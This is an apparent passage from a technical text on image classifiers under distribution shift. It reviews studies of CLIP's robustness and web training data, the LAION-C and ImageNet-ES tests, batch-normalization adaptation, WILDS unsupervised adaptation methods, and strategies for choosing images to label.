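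The remaining explanations for CLIP's effective robustness also failed. Networks trained on ImageNet with several losses of the same type as CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. Changing the text prompts that CLIP uses to name the classes sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Earlier subsampling experiments, including those of Taori and colleagues, had already ruled out training set size alone.

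The remaining explanation is the training distribution. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to its greater diversity, but their experiments compare whole datasets and don't separate diversity from the datasets' other differences. The caption experiment is also weak evidence about the hardest shifts, because its best model with natural captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches.

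### Removing the test conditions from web data

A model trained on a web-scale dataset might look robust simply because the dataset contains the test conditions. LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the closest matches and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity s of two images by comparing their embeddings. For each test image t, they deleted every web image x with

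s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), taken over all ImageNet training images x′,

so the remaining web images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. They started from about 200 million web images without duplicates, plus the ImageNet training set. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent:

| Web images removed | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
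| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the training images closest to the test sketches lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP still had an advantage of about 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches were not the main cause. But they deleted a sketch of a dog, for example, only if it closely resembled a test image, and they left millions of other sketches in the training data.

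Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style in their next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 random web images as natural, rendition (drawings, paintings, graphics and the like) or ambiguous. They used most of these to train classifiers, then sorted the remaining web images with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision. This produced sets of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the web images left after the first study's largest removal.

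They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned versions of standard test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

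Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training data contained none. The ratio stayed close to 0.4 on most rendition test sets as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more ordinary photographs did not close the gap.

The two results are compatible. To do well on drawings, CLIP needed drawings in its training data, but not similar drawings of the same objects. It may recognize a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, a possibility that the first study raised but did not test. The broad dataset had brought the drawing style inside the source support.

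The share of renditions could be fairly small. The model trained on random web images did almost as well as the one whose training data was 23% renditions, although an estimated 8% to 14% of the web images were renditions and many more were ambiguous. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Their advice on the best mixture is harder to use because the paper gives the ratio of renditions to natural images as 1:3 to 1:1 in one place and 1:1 to 3:1 in another.

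For many vision systems, results on photographs matter more than results on drawings. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong), the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered web data. Broad photographic data therefore helps with new photographs. The study did not remove particular angles, places or kinds of weather from the training photographs, so it is unclear how much of this robustness is general and how much comes from training on the same conditions.

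### Distortions that web data lack

The corruptions in ImageNet-C have the same problem, because the web has many blurred and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions that are unlikely to appear online. One rebuilds an image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another replaces it with short, bent vertical lines. The other four shift strips of the image sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small stickers, and brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths. The task has 16 broad classes, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

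LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with about 40 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best model averaged 67.5% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best human results and 47.0% for the average person. A standard ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. On a sample of the images, two general-purpose models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

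The strongest models had therefore learned something that carried over to distortions they had probably never seen. Li and colleagues suspect that this includes using the background to identify an object hidden by shapes or stickers, which people do less well. The contribution of web data in particular is less clear. A mid-sized transformer pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, while one pretrained on the larger 21,000-class version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, though the two models also differ in image resolution and patch size.

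The ImageNet-ES photographs, taken of a screen under different lights and camera settings, give another reason not to judge a dataset by its size. Baek and colleagues tested three pretrained models with about 90 million parameters each:

| Model | Training images | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet, about 1.2 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% |
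| OpenCLIP-b | LAION, 2 billion | 94.3% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| DINOv2-b | 142 million, curated | 93.6% | 74.5% | 73.9% |

DINOv2-b lost the least accuracy, even though it was trained on less than a tenth as many images as OpenCLIP-b. Careful selection of those images may be part of the reason, but the models also differ in training method.

### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

Once a system is running in a new place, unlabelled images from there cost almost nothing to collect. The simplest way to use them requires a network with batch normalization. A batch normalization layer computes (z − μ)/σ for each internal feature z, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images.

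Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear images, so an object that produces a value of 3 gets a normalized value of 1. If fog halves every value of this feature, the same object produces 1.5. Normalizing with the stored clear-image statistics gives −0.5, so the later layers receive a misleading signal. The foggy images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and normalizing with those statistics gives 1 again.

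Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combine the source statistics (μ_s, σ_s²) with statistics from n target images (μ_t, σ_t²):

μ̄ = N/(N + n) × μ_s + n/(N + n) × μ_t

σ̄² = N/(N + n) × σ_s² + n/(N + n) × σ_t²

The method changes only the network's normalization statistics. N sets the weight of the source statistics, measured in target images. With N = 16 and 16 foggy images, the mean in the example is 1.5 and the object's normalized value is 0, so the correction is only partial. With N = 0, the network uses only the target statistics, which works best when there are many target images.

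On ImageNet-C, adaptation lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. AugMix alone gave a slightly smaller improvement. The two gains add up, since adaptation also lowered the error of a network trained with AugMix from 65.3 to 51.0. All 25 of the standard architectures tested improved, typically by about 10 points.

With N = 16, even one image lowered the ResNet-50's error to 71.4. Without the source statistics, the method needed about eight images to beat the unadapted network, and 32 gave most of the gain. Such small batches probably work because each image contributes many values to a feature's average, one for every position in the picture.

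The gains were much smaller outside this setting, as the accuracy of the same ResNet-50 shows:

| Test images | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions mixed together | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| ObjectNet | 21.8% | 24.0% |

Mixing the corruptions removed almost all of the gain. Statistics averaged over fog, noise and blur suit none of them, so a camera that moves between tunnels and sunlight needs separate statistics for each. ObjectNet has the same problem because its angles and backgrounds differ from picture to picture. The method needed more than 64 images there before it helped. It brought no improvement on ImageNet-V2, and the error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. An unusual mix of classes in the window could also distort the statistics. If every picture in the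 window shows a fox, the new mean includes features that foxes share, and the layer subtracts them.

Large-scale pretraining also removed the benefit of adaptation. Adaptation lowered the corruption error of one network trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was first pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its error was 51.7 without adaptation and 51.6 with it. For a larger network with the same pretraining, Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation raised the error from 45.7 to 47.3. Most vision transformers can't be adapted this way, because they normalize each image by its own statistics and have no stored averages to replace.

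### Training on unlabelled images from the new setting

More extensive methods retrain the whole network. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight WILDS datasets and compared several of these methods. The methods fall into three families.

CORAL and DANN train the network to produce similar features for source and target images. CORAL penalizes differences in the features' means and covariances, and DANN penalizes features that let a domain classifier distinguish the two sets. Both methods can discourage useful features if the class proportions differ between source and target. Suppose half the source images and a tenth of the target images show a tumour. A perfect tumour feature, equal to 1 for a tumour and 0 otherwise, averages 0.5 in the source and 0.1 in the target, so the penalty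 discourages the network from learning it.

Self-training uses the network's own predictions on target images as labels, called pseudo-labels. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update them continually during training. Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" to completion, then trains a "student" on the teacher's labels with heavily altered images, and may repeat the cycle. Scattered mistakes in the pseudo-labels tend to average out, but retraining reinforces consistent ones, such as when a network labels every snowy picture as a fox although only 20% of them show one.

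SwAV, from the third family, first learns features without labels by grouping images into clusters, so that two altered versions of the same image fall into the same cluster. The model is then fine-tuned on the labelled source images.

The results under shift on three tasks were:

| Training | Camelyon17, new hospital (accuracy, %) | FMoW, later years (worst-region accuracy, %) | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1, %) |
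|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only, no augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Source labels only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

(FMoW asks for the use of land or buildings in satellite images. All rows except the first use augmentation.)

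Only Noisy Student and SwAV beat ordinary training, and only on the tumour and satellite images. The gain on the tumour images was large. SwAV used about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the new hospital. Its results also varied much less between runs than those of ordinary training, which had a standard deviation of 7.4 points. On iWildCam, the 819,120 unlabelled pictures came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them test cameras, which may be why the pictures didn't help.

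No method beat ordinary training on two further image tasks, estimating wealth from satellite pictures and finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Most of these methods had worked well on a standard test of the shift from photographs to sketches, so success on that test was a poor guide to performance on these tasks. The networks tested are small by current standards, and the large CLIP model that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned beat all of them on the tumour task without using any unlabelled images from the new hospital.

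### What labels add

For two of these tasks, Sagawa and colleagues had the true labels of the "unlabelled" images, so they could measure how much the labels improved accuracy. On FMoW, adding 173,208 labelled images from the later years raised worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 58.7%. The best method without those labels had gained 3 points. Accuracy on the source distribution rose much less, from 60.6% to 65.4%, so the gap between source and worst-region accuracy shrank from 25.8 points to 6.7.

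On iWildCam, labels for the pictures from other cameras raised the score at the test cameras from 32.2 to 44.0. The score at familiar cameras also rose, from 47.0 to 54.6, so the gap shrank only from 14.8 points to 10.6. Labels from the new setting itself closed more of the gap than labels from other new settings, but this compares only one task of each kind, so the tasks themselves may explain the difference.

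LAION-C is a more extreme case, in which the shift is known exactly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer on more than 336,000 labelled images with LAION-C's six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to about 80% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 70% to about 96% on shifted strips. On the strongest vertical lines, it rose from 19% to 90%. (The paper's figures for shapes and stickers are inconsistent.) The distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object, so most of the lost accuracy had been due to the model. The gains show how much accuracy training on a known distortion can recover, but they are not evidence that the model would be robust to an unknown one.

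Accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%, but fine-tuning can do more harm in other settings. Fang and colleagues cite work by Anders Andreassen and others in which effective robustness declined almost steadily as fine-tuning continued. A model tuned to one new hospital therefore needs retesting on data from the old hospitals and any others it serves.

These experiments used hundreds of thousands of labels and included no tests with smaller numbers, so they provide little evidence of what a few hundred would achieve. An engineer can find out by training on 100, 200 and 400 labelled target images and plotting accuracy on a separate labelled set. If the curve is still rising steeply at 400, more labels are probably worth buying.

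Sometimes labelled images of a new condition don't require any new labelling. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, then repeated this with half of them replaced by ImageNet-ES photographs, which kept the labels of the pictures they showed. The test used other pictures and other manual settings, but the same equipment:

| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
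|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, crops and flips | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half photographs, crops and flips | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half photographs, with colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on the photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points. AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on synthetic corruptions by about as much, but slightly lowered accuracy on the real photographs. Even with the photographs, the network was still 30 points less accurate on ImageNet-ES than on ordinary pictures. Training cannot recover all of that loss, because the worst camera settings left little of the picture visible.

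### Choosing which images to label

Suppose the engineer has 10,000 unlabelled images from a new site, of which 200 show snow, and a simple program can recognize snow. A random sample of 590 images will include about 12 snowy ones. Labelling half of the snowy images and 5% of the others also takes 590 labels, but gives 100 labelled images of snow. If the model fails on snowy images, this is probably a much better training set.

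Selecting images this way also creates a covariate shift, but it is harmless because the choice depends only on the image, which leaves p(y|x) unchanged, and the engineer knows the importance weights exactly. Each snowy image counts as 1/0.5 = 2 images and each of the others as 1/0.05 = 20, which restores the original 200 and 9,800. As described earlier, the weights may have little effect on the training of a large network, but applying them to labelled images held out from training still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

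There is good evidence that selecting images finds failures faster than choosing them at random. In the screen and print tests described earlier, Wei and colleagues found far more failures with a ranking based on synthetic corruptions than they would have with a random choice of the same size. A ranking based on the same number of milder, more natural changes found fewer, by 7 percentage points on screens and 8 on prints. However, these rankings were used to choose labelled pictures to photograph again for a test, not new images for training.

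The images a model fails on are not always the best ones to train it on. If the engineer picks the images with the lowest confidence, many may show fog so thick that the annotator can't see the road either, and labelling them improves the network little. This rule also misses confident mistakes, such as an empty snowy clearing classified as a fox. Picking the images least like the source data can waste labels on changes that don't lower accuracy, so part of the labelling budget should go to random images, as in the audits described earlier.
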